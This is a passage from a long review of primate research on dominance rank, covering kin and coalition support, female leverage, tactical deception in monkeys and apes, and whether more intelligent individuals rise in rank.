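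Wild baboons depart from the pattern more often. Duke Today (2014) reported that Amanda Lea, Susan Alberts and colleagues analysed encounters from 1977 to 2010 in nine groups of yellow baboons in Kenya. According to the Amboseli Baboon Research Project's *family influences dominance rank in female baboons*, many females did not hold their expected rank on reaching adulthood, but often moved to it over the next few years. Having a mother and maternal sisters in the group strongly predicted the rank a female reached.

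### Chapais's experiments on Japanese macaques

The baboon evidence suggests that relatives raise a female's rank, but a dominant family may also be large because of its rank. High-ranking females generally eat better, mature faster and produce more offspring. A female without a mother may also be weaker, as orphaned chimpanzees are.

Group size also complicates the comparison. When a macaque group splits permanently, it usually divides along family lines. *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure* points out that small, newly formed groups may therefore contain fewer families. Kinship, rank and group size can then vary together, so a correlation between any two may be due to the third.

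Bernard Chapais and François Larose avoided these problems by changing which relatives were present. They worked with a captive group of Japanese macaques made up of three families with similar numbers of animals of each age and sex. From these they formed small subgroups, each containing peers from different families and the mother or older sister of one subordinate peer. None of the other peers had a relative with them.

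The subordinate peer rose above the peers who had dominated her. Chapais and Larose then removed her mother or sister and left the peers together. All five reversed orders they tested this way remained stable. The females who had lost rank did not challenge the new order, even though they had dominated the same peer for much of their lives.

This is much stronger causal evidence than a field correlation. Each peer had the same body, upbringing and family history before and after each reversal. The researchers decided which peer would have an ally, so a female's health or popularity could not have attracted her mother to the subgroup. The reversals also happened too soon for better food to have made the newly dominant female larger.

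Primatologists distinguish a macaque's basic rank, which appears when two animals meet alone, from its dependent rank, which appears when relatives or other allies are near. In these experiments, a rank that began as dependent persisted after the ally had gone. Chapais and Larose conclude that a female can acquire rank quickly, and can then keep it without help as long as her subordinates can't form coalitions. They also suggest that macaques avoid risky challenges, which would explain why the displaced peers did not try to regain their rank.

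That condition about coalitions matters in a normal group. Chapais and Larose cite observations in which subordinates joined with relatives and outranked a dominant female who was alone. In the experiment, the displaced peers had no relatives to help them, so it can't show that a lone female would keep her rank against a whole family. It also compared peers, so it doesn't show how long a small female could dominate a much larger one without support. All five reversals came from one captive group, in which a defeated animal could not leave.

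### Bonobo females and their coalitions

Bonobo females leave their families at maturity, so they usually lack the family support that female macaques have, and they are smaller than the males in their new community. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines how they still gain power over these males. The study uses records from six wild communities at three sites in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which add up to 30 years when each community's years are counted separately.

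Males submitted to females in 61% of 1,786 one-on-one conflicts, but the figure ranged from 18% in one community in 2016 to 100% in another in 1998. In more detailed records covering 15 years in five communities, the average female outranked about 70% of the males. A female held the highest rank in only seven of those 15 years. In at least two communities, the top-ranking male's mother lived in the group, so some of these males may also have depended on female support.

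Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for why females had more power in some communities and years than in others:

- **Winning and losing.** In a computer model called DomWorld, a larger proportion of males leads to more fights between males. Loser effects then push some males below some of the females. Females should therefore have more power where males make up more of the community.
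- **Control over mating.** Female bonobos have sexual swellings that signal possible fertility but do not reliably show when they ovulate. If several females have full swellings at once, one male can't guard them all, so aggression should bring him less benefit and females should have more power.
- **Coalitions.** Females should have more power where they attack together more often, especially if they attack males.

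Only the coalition explanation had support. Females won more conflicts with males in communities and years with more female coalitions, and 85% of these coalitions targeted males. The proportion of males ranged from 24% to 57% but had no detectable relationship with how often females won. The share of days on which more than one female had a full swelling ranged from 5% to 73% but didn't predict female power either.

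The evidence for coalitions is less decisive than the contrast with the other two explanations suggests. The link between coalitions and winning conflicts was very clear in one version of the statistical model. In another, which allowed the effect of coalitions to differ between communities, a link that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The results for rank were weaker still, although they became clearer when the researchers counted only coalitions against males. With five communities, it is hard to tell a general effect from the peculiarities of one or two.

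Dominance could also lead to coalitions, since females who already dominate males may attack them together more readily. Unlike Chapais and Larose, Surbeck and colleagues did not change which animals were present. But they counted wins only in conflicts with a single aggressor, so the females' wins did not include group attacks. A female seems to benefit from earlier group attacks even when she confronts a male alone.

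This may explain how relatively rare coalitions could have a lasting effect. Researchers saw one coalition every 11 days of observation in the community where they were most common, and one every 204 days where they were rarest. Of 57 female coalitions against males in two communities between 2016 and 2018, only two seem to have caused an injury. But males sometimes stay away from the community for days or weeks after females attack them. If a male remembers such an attack, he has a reason to give way to one of the females later, much as the macaque peers kept yielding after the mother or sister had left.

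The females' motives are uncertain. At some sites, their coalitions mostly formed after a male attacked a female or her offspring, but observers often could not identify a trigger. Males joined 28% of the female coalitions, though they followed the leading females.

### Power that does not need force

Females can combine their strength by forming coalitions. They can also gain power by having something that males want but can't take by force, such as a skill, information or the chance to father offspring. Biologists call this kind of power leverage. It resembles the bargaining power of an irreplaceable coalition partner, except that the female doesn't need to join a fight.

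In *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (2025), Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues compared published data from 253 populations of 121 primate species. They classed a population as strictly dominated by one sex if that sex won more than 90% of contests between males and females, or if the original researchers reported that that sex was always dominant.

Numerical data on who won these contests covered 151 populations of 84 species. Males were strictly dominant in 25 populations (17%) and females in 20 (13%). Neither sex was strictly dominant in the other 106 (70%), but the sexes were not necessarily equal in most of these, because a population in which males won 85% of contests would also fall in this group. Females won 18% of contests on average in species that live in groups, compared with 82% in solitary species and 92% in species that live in pairs.

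Huchard and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how much control females have over their own mating. If a male can't force a female to mate or keep her away from other males, he has to gain her acceptance, and attacking her may reduce his chances. A female who lives in trees can escape a male more easily than one on the ground. A female who is receptive only briefly, as lemurs are, has to resist unwanted males for less time. Female bonobos, by contrast, appear receptive for long periods, which makes it hard for a male to guard one until she ovulates.

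The comparison supports several parts of this explanation. Females had more power in tree-dwelling species and in species with short receptive periods. Strict female dominance occurred in 53% of monogamous cases but in none where several females mate only with the same male. Contrary to one prediction, females had more power when fewer were receptive at the same time, although this should make it easier for a male to monopolise each one. Huchard and colleagues suggest that scarcity may give a receptive female leverage, but they think other differences between the species are a more realistic explanation.

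Physical strength still explains part of the pattern. In species whose males and females are similar in body and canine size, females typically won 84% of contests against males. Power shifted rapidly toward males once they were more than 50% heavier than females. A female as large as a male can both refuse to mate with him and beat him in a fight, so the comparison can't fully separate leverage from strength. Huchard and colleagues tested each trait separately and acknowledge that many are related.

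Female power was also more common in species whose females compete intensely with each other, for example by driving others out of the group. Such competition might make females better fighters. Females tended to have less power in species whose mothers carry their infants instead of leaving them in a nest or tree, perhaps because a mother who fights a male puts her infant at risk.

Huchard and colleagues found that, across species, female coalitions did not predict female dominance over males. This seems to conflict with the bonobo study, but Surbeck and colleagues measured how often bonobo females formed coalitions, while Huchard and colleagues compared species that form them with species that don't. Their comparison also counted species whose female coalitions attack only other females, which may not help females dominate males. Huchard and colleagues suggest that coalitions among female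 bonobos may be an unusual or partial route to power.

The studies also differ on control over mating. Among bonobos, the number of females with full swellings did not explain differences between communities and years. Surbeck and colleagues consider it possible that control over mating still made male bonobos less aggressive over many generations, which would affect all six communities. They also cite an earlier study in which a female was more likely to win against a male when she had a full swelling.

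### Female chimpanzees at a sanctuary

In wild chimpanzee communities, adult males dominate all the adult females. *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees* (Bryer, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes when females have enough food to spend more time together. Observers watched 17 males and 28 females for about 1,103 hours over two years at Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda, where the chimpanzees roam about 40 hectares of forest and caretakers feed them several times a day.

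Females groomed others and stayed close to them about as often as males did, unlike most wild females. Females made an average of 23% of their attacks and threats in coalitions, compared with 6.5% for males. Observers recorded 59 coalitions among adults, 21 of them entirely female. Twelve of those 21 targeted a male, usually one of the lowest-ranking.

When Bryer and colleagues ranked both sexes together, nine females placed above at least one male. They outranked only males among the three lowest, who were 17 to 19 years old. Wild males begin to enter the adult hierarchy by dominating each adult female in turn, so these three may have been taking longer than usual to do this.

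The individual encounters show much less female power than the ranking does. Females directed 467 pant-grunts at males, and no male gave one to a female. Males won 380 aggressive encounters with females and lost 14, or about 4%. Males in this group would be strictly dominant by the standard Huchard and colleagues used.

A female could still rank above a male because the scoring method, David's score, gives more weight to results against strong opponents and compares each animal with the whole group. One high-ranking female gave 25 pant-grunts, all to the three highest-ranking males. A low-ranking male gave 23, but to seven males, some only middle-ranking. He therefore ranked below her, even though no male ever pant-grunted to a female. The ranking shows that some females had better records than some males, but it doesn't show that they dominated those males directly.

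Ten of the females' 14 wins were against the three lowest-ranking males, so there is some direct evidence of female power. Food may not be the only reason for that power, since the females were on birth control and had few infants to protect, and most of the chimpanzees were orphans who had grown up together. Bryer and colleagues did not test whether the females with the most support reached the highest ranks.

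### Birth, numbers, biology and intelligence

A young macaque has to learn whom she can dominate. *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales* cites research in which laboratory-reared rhesus infants seem to have learned their relative ranks after eight months with their mothers, and these ranks usually remained stable after separation. But if nearly every infant learns this, the ability to learn it can't explain why one female outranks another. A slow learner with a high-ranking mother might still rank above a clever female from a low-ranking family.

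The experiments on Japanese macaques support this view because the researchers supplied the ally, so a female could rise without having to find her mother, win her trust or judge when to ask for help. Female chimpanzees at Gombe may need even less skill at forming alliances, since Foerster and colleagues found that they rise mainly by outliving or outstaying the females above them.

Choosing allies outside the family may require more intelligence. *Prosociality in a despotic society* describes Japanese macaque females from large families who formed alliances with non-relatives and outranked sisters who had been above them. Researchers had assembled those groups artificially, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere. Chapais, in *Kinship, competence and cooperation in primates*, argues that researchers have probably overestimated the role of kinship, and that animals should choose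 partners by competence for many activities. A macaque who did this would need to judge others' abilities as well as recognise her relatives.

Control over mating depends much more on biology. A female lemur can benefit from a short receptive period without understanding why males treat her differently. She may still use her leverage well or badly, but the comparison across species did not measure this.

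The case for social intelligence is strongest in female bonobos, because they need to cooperate with mostly unrelated females. But Surbeck and colleagues measured how often females attacked together, not how well they chose partners. Larger numbers or a greater willingness to fight could produce the same result. They also note that earlier bonobo research found no link between a female's rank relative to males and whether particular partners were available. A better test would follow females of similar age and size after they join a new community. If those who chose well-supported partners later dominated more males than those who formed as many coalitions with poorly supported partners, skill in choosing allies would be a likely reason.

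## What does deception win?

An animal that can't win a fight or find an ally might still get its way by misleading a stronger animal. In one troop of chacma baboons, a young male attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running over a hill. The young male stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they spot a predator or another troop, though observers with binoculars could see nothing there. The adults stopped, looked the same way and did not attack him.

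In tactical deception, an animal misleads another to its own advantage by using normal behaviour in an unusual setting. In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) use the term to separate such flexible acts from permanent disguises like camouflage. Their definition also requires that the two animals know each other and that the deceiver usually uses the act honestly.

The definition of tactical deception doesn't require an intention to create a false belief. The young baboon may have intended the adults to believe that danger was near, or he may have learned that staring into the distance tends to end a chase, with no idea of what the others believed.

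### A catalogue of rare events

Any one fieldworker sees few such incidents and may hesitate to publish them. Whiten and Byrne therefore sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists asking for cases that fitted their definition. They received 75 records, kept even the doubtful ones and added a few from published work. The deceivers in these records hid something, drew attention away from it, gave a false impression of themselves, turned a third animal against their target, or diverted an attacker toward a bystander.

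A juvenile baboon screamed when he came near a feeding adult female, although she had not threatened him. The troop's only adult male ran over, the female retreated, and the juvenile took her feeding spot. He did this three times within minutes, and the third time the male chased the female and lunged at her as if to bite.

The number of recorded cases of deception in a species depends heavily on how many researchers study it. Of the primatologists who received the questionnaire, 59 studied the group of monkeys that includes baboons and macaques, while only seven studied lemurs and their relatives. Suppose researchers have reported 12 cases in a baboon species with 600 papers about it, and one case in a lemur species with 50. The baboon has 12 times as many reports but also 12 times as many papers, so these figures give no reason to think it deceives more often.

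*Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992) corrected for how much researchers had studied each group. Chimpanzees and baboons still had high rates of deception, while lemurs and their relatives had none. Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp then compared 18 species in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). Species with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, had more reports of deception after a correction for observer effort. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. The result fits the social brain hypothesis, which holds that the demands of group life drove the growth of primate brains.

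McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, got a different result from an updated catalogue of 24 species. They controlled for the number of papers on each species, and gave species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. Species with more points had more reports of deception, but neocortex size no longer made a significant difference. Among free-ranging animals, its estimated effect was still positive but very uncertain, so the study doesn't rule out a link with brain size. But it suggests the link is less secure than Byrne and Corp's analysis implied.

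Correcting for effort can't remove every bias, because a researcher who expects chimpanzees to be clever may report more deception per hour of watching than one who expects little from gorillas. Whiten and Byrne raised this problem themselves. Lefebvre (2010), in *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild*, defends such counts partly because the survey also covered species in which observers had never seen deception. That helps with missing reports, but most of the reports are still anecdotes. And even if large-brained species deceive more, the cleverest baboon in a troop may not deceive more than its companions or gain more by it.

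### Hidden food and a rival's view

In the early 1970s the psychologist Emil Menzel hid food in a large outdoor enclosure, showed one young chimpanzee where it was, and released the whole group. A female called Belle led the others to the food until a dominant male, Rock, began to take it from her. After that, she sat on the food instead of uncovering it when he was near. Rock learned to push her aside, so she sat farther away and waited until he looked elsewhere. Sometimes she led him in the wrong direction. Rock would wander off, then turn round just as she was about to reach for the food.

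*Chimpanzee uses manipulative gaze cues to conceal and reveal information* (2016) repeated this kind of test with one pair of chimpanzees, in which only the subordinate had seen where the food was. It examined how the dominant's search followed where the subordinate looked and moved, and found that the subordinate's gaze could both hide and reveal the food. Belle and the subordinate in this study both had many chances to learn from their rivals' reactions, so their tactics don't prove that they understood what their rivals believed.

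Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello designed simpler contests that left less room for such learning. In experiments published in 2000, a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. The subordinate, who usually had a short head start, tended to go for the hidden piece. This preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so the subordinate was not simply attracted to food beside a barrier.

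The next year they tested whether subordinates also took account of what a rival had seen earlier. The subordinate always watched a person hide the food, but the dominant watched only sometimes. Subordinates got more food when the dominant had not watched. They also did better when the researchers replaced a dominant who had seen the hiding with one who had not. In these tests, subordinates mostly exploited a rival's ignorance. But in 2006 the same three researchers found that chimpanzees competing with a person for food preferred to approach it from behind an opaque barrier, which is closer to active concealment.

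### False alarms and quiet matings

Tufted capuchins in Argentina's Iguazú National Park give a "hiccup" call when they see a cat or a snake. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, tested whether they also use it to get food. He put pieces of banana on wooden platforms hanging in the trees, and observers followed one or two monkeys each time the group came to feed. He counted hiccups as a false alarm only if a monkey gave at least two within three seconds and there was no apparent cause, such as a predator, another monkey's alarm or an attack on the caller.

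In 321 feeding experiments, observers followed a monkey 499 times and recorded a false alarm in 25 (5%) of these observation periods. Low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of the 25. Callers were within two metres of a platform with food 80% of the time, although they spent only about 43% of their time that close. Most also called more often when the food was on three platforms or fewer, which made it easier for dominant monkeys to monopolize. Wheeler had predicted that they would call more when there was less food, but they did not. One or more monkeys fled after ten of the alarms, and in seven of those cases the caller probably got more to eat.

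Geladas, close relatives of baboons, live in open Ethiopian grassland with few places to hide. Each breeding unit has a leader male and up to a dozen females, and some have a few subordinate males. Aliza le Roux and colleagues watched 19 units for three years and recorded 939 matings between a leader and one of his females and 93 between a female and a subordinate. Live Science's *Gelada Baboons Keep Sexual Infidelity Hush-Hush* reports that females were more likely to mate with subordinates when the leader was at least 20 metres away. These pairs also called much less often than leaders and females did. Normal mating calls carry more than 30 metres, according to the University of Michigan's *Secret rendezvous*, so a leader 20 metres away might have heard a noisy pair.

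### Learned tricks or insight into other minds?

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that almost 20 years of research had produced no convincing evidence that any nonhuman primate understands what others think. Much of the evidence on deception has a simpler explanation. A capuchin might call near food by chance, see the others jump off the platform and find itself alone with the bananas. After that, it only needs to associate calling with food. Wheeler also suggests that low-ranking monkeys may call because they feel stressed when dominant monkeys keep them away from food, since captive capuchins with higher levels of a stress hormone give more of these calls. Kean, Tiddi and colleagues investigated anxiety as a possible cause in *Feeling anxious?* (2017) and noted a lack of evidence that such deception needs complex thought.

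Great tits, which are small birds, use much the same tactic. Wheeler describes an experiment in which they gave false alarms near food when their companions were of similar or higher rank, but not when the companions were easy to drive away. If great tits can learn when a false alarm is worthwhile, the same pattern in capuchins is weak evidence that capuchins understand other minds.

In another experiment, rhesus and long-tailed macaques had opaque screens they could mate behind. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* reports that females and lower-ranking males moved away from the alpha before mating but did not seek out the screens. To keep their distance, they need only have learned that mating near the alpha leads to trouble. Liesbeth Sterck, who has studied concealed mating in long-tailed macaques, told Live Science that the geladas' silence could be learned too. Le Roux thinks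 it more likely that the geladas take account of what the leader can see and hear.

Some older anecdotes are harder to explain by a simple rule. The primatologist Hans Kummer watched a female hamadryas baboon spend 20 minutes shifting about two metres, while seated, to a spot behind a rock. There she groomed a young male, which the unit's leader often didn't tolerate. From his resting place, the leader could see her back and the top of her head but probably not her hands or the young male. Her position fitted what the leader could see rather than what she could see, although a single case could be luck.

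The experiments by Hare and colleagues are better evidence, but they were also disputed. Daniel Povinelli and a colleague failed to replicate the barrier result, and argued that a subordinate might simply have learned to avoid food that a dominant is facing. Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello later found the original preference again in a larger testing area, and suggested that the smaller space in Povinelli's study had changed how the animals competed.

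In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that apes predict actions only from learned rules about behaviour. They let some apes examine an opaque barrier up close, and others a see-through one that looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which someone moved an object while an actor stood behind such a barrier. Those that had examined the opaque barrier tended to look where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups saw the actor behave the same way, so the apes seem to have used their own experience of the barrier to predict what he would do.

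Great apes therefore probably have some grasp of what others can see and know, but it isn't clear that they use it to plant false beliefs. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal could also work out what it would do in another's position, without assuming anything about the other's mind. For monkeys, learning explains most of the evidence well enough. The dispute matters much less for judging what deception gains than for judging the animals' intelligence, because a capuchin gets the banana whether or not it understands what others believe.

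### Food, matings and escape

Deceivers mostly gained small amounts of food that a dominant would otherwise have eaten. Figan, a chimpanzee who later became an alpha at Gombe, repeatedly got up and led a group away from a feeding area, then came back alone about ten minutes later to eat the bananas. A gorilla that had spotted an edible vine sat down and groomed herself until the others had passed, then climbed up to fetch it. After a male baboon killed an antelope, a female groomed him until he lay back, then ran off with the carcass. The capuchins' false alarms are the best evidence because Wheeler recorded failures as well as successes. Only 28% of the alarms probably brought the caller extra food.

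Matings can be worth much more. Earlier research on geladas found that subordinate males sired about 17% of the offspring in their units, but they accounted for only 9% of the matings that le Roux and colleagues saw. Observers perhaps missed some of the quiet ones, though the two figures come from different studies. Some of these offspring may not result from concealment, since a leader may tolerate some matings or be too busy to stop them.

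KMO, an ageing yellow baboon, ranked eighth of 13 adult males, but only the alpha spent more days with fertile females. When another male started a coalition to take a fertile female from a high-ranking male, KMO joined in from the background, then ran off with the female while her partner was chasing the male who had started it. KMO may have learned from experience that this worked, without setting out to mislead anyone.

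Deception also helps some animals escape an attack. Yukimaru Sugiyama described a five-year-old Japanese macaque that chased a nearby female after the second-ranking male caught it feeding. The older male joined the chase, and the young one went back to eating for half a minute. Sugiyama saw similar behaviour more than 50 times in 27 years. Capuchins often give hiccup calls when another monkey attacks them, which can end the attack suddenly. Wheeler left those calls out of his count of false alarms because the caller might have been reacting to the aggression itself.

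### Has deception ever raised an animal's rank?

No well-documented case shows that deception by itself raised an animal's rank. The most promising candidates come from the power struggles at Arnhem. In one, a male sitting with his back to a challenger heard hooting and bared his teeth in a nervous grin. He pressed his lips together with his fingers three times before the grin stopped, and only then turned round and displayed back at his rival. This may have kept him from looking frightened at a critical moment, but no one can tell whether the challenger would have acted differently if he had seen the grin.

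Yeroen limped for nearly a week after Nikkie hurt his hand, but according to de Waal, only when Nikkie could see him. The limp may have spared Yeroen another attack, but it did not put him above Nikkie. He regained influence through his alliances.

Figan's trick with the bananas supports his reputation for cunning, but it won him food years before he became alpha, and he later had his brother's help. Mike's charges with kerosene cans are closer to an example of a male raising his rank by bluff, if the noise made him seem more dangerous than he was. However, a charging display is a normal way to challenge a rival, so it isn't clear that Mike misled anyone about what he was doing.

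False alarms may be a particularly poor way to rise in rank. When a capuchin's call empties a feeding platform, the others are fleeing a supposed predator rather than yielding to the caller, so they have no reason to give way to it the next time they meet. The callers in Wheeler's study were nearly all low-ranking because a dominant monkey can push others off the food. Deception gave subordinates some of the benefits of high rank without changing the hierarchy.

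Deception's effect on rank would also be hard to detect, especially if it is small. Researchers would need to record many deceptive acts by known animals, then compare those animals' Elo scores over time with the scores of others of similar age, strength and support. Even in feeding experiments that gave low-ranking capuchins a strong reason to call, observers recorded a false alarm in only one observation period in 20.

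### Detection and punishment

A trick that works once may fail when the same animals meet again. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, describe how capuchins are more likely to ignore "hiccup" alarm calls while competing for food than at other times. They still look around about as often, but they flee less, so the caller gets fewer chances to take their place. To test whether the monkeys could hear the difference between false and real alarms, the researchers played both when no monkeys were competing for food. The monkeys reacted to both at the same rate, so they probably respond to the situation, not to the sound of the call. They may distrust hiccups near food, or they may ignore all calls while competing.

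It makes sense for monkeys to keep reacting to some false alarms. Suppose a monkey loses one piece of banana by fleeing, while ignoring a real predator does it as much harm, on average, as losing 100 pieces. It should flee whenever more than one alarm in 100 is real. Deceivers can exploit this caution for a long time, but only for small prizes. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found deceptive alarms in another species in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* Those monkeys reacted more often when competition was high, and the study found no direct evidence that they had a defence against deception.

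Chimpanzees can respond to deception with deception. One chimpanzee closed a metal box of bananas when a second chimpanzee came into view, then sat down and looked around as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, hid behind a tree and watched. When the first chimpanzee opened the box again, the newcomer drove him off and ate the bananas.

Punishment seems less effective. Gelada leaders attacked after about 20% of the matings between females and subordinates, but most of the pairs soon resumed mating in secret. Fear of attack may still prevent some matings. *Oestrous females avoid mating in front of adult male bystanders* found that female chacma baboons solicited fewer matings when other adult males were watching, although earlier research had found no sign that rivals attacked them within 15 minutes of mating.

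McNally and Jackson's mathematical model suggests why deceivers might persist without taking over. In the model, some animals help only partners who seem to cooperate, others cheat openly, and deceivers cheat but lose a little by hiding it. If hiding always works equally well, deceivers either can't spread or drive out the cooperators, after which open cheats replace the deceivers. If cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes common, cooperators and deceivers can coexist. Suppose helping takes 0.5 points from the giver and adds 1.5 to the receiver, hiding takes 0.2 from the deceiver, and cooperators mistakenly help even an open cheat a fifth of the time. The population then settles at about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers.

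A deceiver can also lose the trust of animals whose help it may need later. When Puist, the high-ranking female at Arnhem, couldn't catch an opponent, she sometimes held out her hand as if to make peace and then grabbed the other chimpanzee. De Waal noticed that low-ranking chimpanzees began to hesitate when she approached. A male whose rank depends on his supporters could easily lose more from that kind of distrust than he would gain from a successful trick.

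## Does the cleverer individual rise?

Deception is only one use of intelligence. An animal that learns quickly, remembers who supports whom and chooses its partners well might gain rank without misleading anyone. The fact that primates have large brains and live in complicated groups does not show that this happens. Group life could have favoured intelligent species over millions of years even if the more intelligent animals within a group do not gain rank over the rest.

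### Group life and brain size

According to the social brain hypothesis, primate brains grew because of the demands of group life. Those demands rise quickly with group size, because an animal must manage its own relationships and may also need to know about everyone else's. In a group of 10, each animal has 9 relationships of its own and the others have 36 among themselves, while in a group of 50 each has 49 and the others have 1,176.

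The idea goes back partly to the primatologist Alison Jolly, who noticed in the 1960s that lemurs were much less skilful than monkeys at handling objects but seemed about as capable socially. Robin Dunbar later tested it with brain measurements in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He found that group size correlated with relative neocortex size across species, but the ecological variables he tested did not. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of.

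Brain size is only an indirect guide to intelligence. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested the animals themselves, giving two tasks to 96 lemurs from six species. Lemurs from species that live in larger groups did better on the social measures but not on the non-social ones. The hypothesis predicts this result, though six species is a small number for such a comparison.

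The main challenge comes from a 2017 study in which Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported that diet, not sociality, predicted primate brain size. An animal that eats fruit has to remember where the trees are and when the fruit ripens, while one that eats leaves or grass finds food almost everywhere. Geladas, which eat grass, live in very large groups but don't have especially large brains.

Diet could also matter as a source of energy. Dunbar (1998) had already noted that fruit-eating primates have relatively large brains, and linked this to the energy a mother can spare for a growing fetus. A rich diet might then supply the energy for a large brain that the animal uses mostly to deal with its companions. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, concluded that both played a part. Researchers still disagree. The link between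 neocortex size and deception has similarly weakened as researchers have added other explanations to their models.

Pawlowski, Lowen and Dunbar (1998) addressed rank more directly. In many primates whose males mate with several females, high-ranking males mate more often. Pawlowski and colleagues found that this correlation was weaker in species with a larger neocortex, whatever the number of males in the group. They had predicted this because males with a larger neocortex should be better at getting round a dominant male who guards the fertile females.

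If that explanation is right, intelligence makes high rank less valuable because it helps a subordinate male mate without rising in rank, much as silence may help a subordinate gelada. But species with a large neocortex differ from others in many ways, including how much choice females have. The comparison also did not test individual males, so those who mated more than expected for their rank could have been the cleverest in their groups or just the ones females preferred.

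### Why a clever species need not have clever leaders

For intelligence to spread by natural selection, cleverer animals must at some point have left more offspring than their companions. They could have done that by finding more food, avoiding predators or keeping their infants alive, without rising in rank.

An ability that all members of a group share can't explain why some outrank others. Nearly all young macaques, for example, learn whom they can dominate. A male chimpanzee may need a good deal of intelligence to take part in coalitions, but if his rivals have about as much, size, health, brothers and luck will determine which of them becomes alpha. So even conclusive proof of the social brain hypothesis would not show that the cleverest male in a group tends to outrank the others. Researchers need to compare individuals to show that.

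### Rated personality at Gombe

One such comparison from Gombe uses people's impressions of the chimpanzees instead of tests. In 2010, twelve field researchers rated 28 males from 1 to 7 on a series of adjectives. Weiss and colleagues combined 19 of the adjectives into six personality traits and compared these with the males' Elo scores.

Two of the traits are somewhat related to intelligence. Chimpanzees high in Dominance (capitalized to distinguish the trait from the relation between two animals) are bold, decisive and independent. Earlier research found that people also tend to see them as intelligent, persistent and manipulative. Chimpanzees high in Openness are curious and inventive.

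Males rated higher on Dominance tended to hold higher rank whatever their age. An association this strong would appear by chance less than once in 1,000 times if the two were unrelated. The association between Openness and rank was nearly as clear, but Weiss and colleagues do not discuss in the main article whether more open males ranked higher or lower. Agreeableness, which covers helpfulness and gentleness, had no detectable link with rank. A model that included age but no personality traits explained 82% of the variation in Elo scores, and adding all six traits raised this to 91%.

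The result for Conscientiousness, which describes a predictable and self-controlled animal, is unclear. Weiss and colleagues write that its overall effect was significant and that the most conscientious males tended to rank lower. But their table of results lists a p-value of 0.658, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that strong about two times in three. Until someone resolves this mismatch, it is safer not to rely on the result.

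A bigger problem is that the raters had known the males for nearly 16 years on average, so they had seen who pant-grunted to whom. The questionnaire had no items about pant-grunts or the results of fights, which reduces the problem. But a male whom everyone gives way to may look decisive, and perhaps intelligent, because of his rank. The raters also scored each male only once, near the end of a record that began in 1978, and some males may have become bolder by then because they had won.

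Raters also agreed only moderately about the same male. Roughly half the variation in the Dominance and Openness scores reflected real differences between the chimpanzees, and the rest was noise. Such noise usually weakens the measured link with rank, so the true association with Dominance could be stronger. Correcting for the noise would not remove the bias from raters knowing the males' ranks.

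Weiss and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chimpanzees rated higher on Dominance did better on cognitive tests. Even if Dominance correlates with both test scores and rank, it doesn't follow that cleverer males rank higher. For example, if Dominance has a correlation of 0.3 with test scores and 0.5 with rank, the correlation between test scores and rank could be anything from −0.68 to 0.98. Only a study that measures both test scores and rank in the same animals can show how they are related.

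### Learning tests and rank

Few studies have measured both cognition and rank, and fewer still can show which came first. Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus* that nobody had explicitly tested whether differences in cognition determine rank. Research on one often leaves out the other. *Linking social attention to reproductive state and future reproduction in female monkeys*, for example, could not account for rank because the researchers had not collected the observations needed to calculate it.

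The best direct test in a primate used 18 Guinea baboons at a research centre in France, which could walk from their enclosure into touchscreen booths whenever they liked. A baboon might earn food by picking the green shape until the rule changed and it had to pick the circle. A flexible baboon soon stops choosing green. *Cognitive flexibility and sociality in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (Gullstrand, Claidière and Fagot, 2024) compared more than two years of results with each baboon's dominance, measured by an Elo score based on who displaced whom at the booths.

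Rank had almost no correlation with errors after a rule change (−0.03) or with the number of trials needed to learn the new rule (−0.01). This does not rule out a modest link. Gullstrand and colleagues estimated that, for an effect of the size they found, the study had a 43% chance of detecting a link with errors and only a 17% chance of detecting one with learning speed.

Flexible baboons were more central in the group's social network, meaning they often kept company with well-connected baboons. The correlations between centrality and the three measures of performance were all between 0.7 and 0.8 in size. Flexibility may help a baboon handle its companions better, or having many companions may give it more practice at handling change.

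Practice at the booths could also explain part of this result. Gullstrand and colleagues measured centrality by which baboons used neighbouring booths at the same time, so a baboon that spent more time there had more chance both to appear sociable and to improve at the task. The six least central baboons tested completed 37 to 438 usable sessions each, while the six most central completed 869 to 1,672.

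Other tests have found no effect of rank either. The Primate Cognition Test Battery is a set of tasks on space, quantities and social understanding. A review, *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, reports that rank made no difference to performance on any of these tasks in olive baboons, long-tailed macaques or two kinds of lemur.

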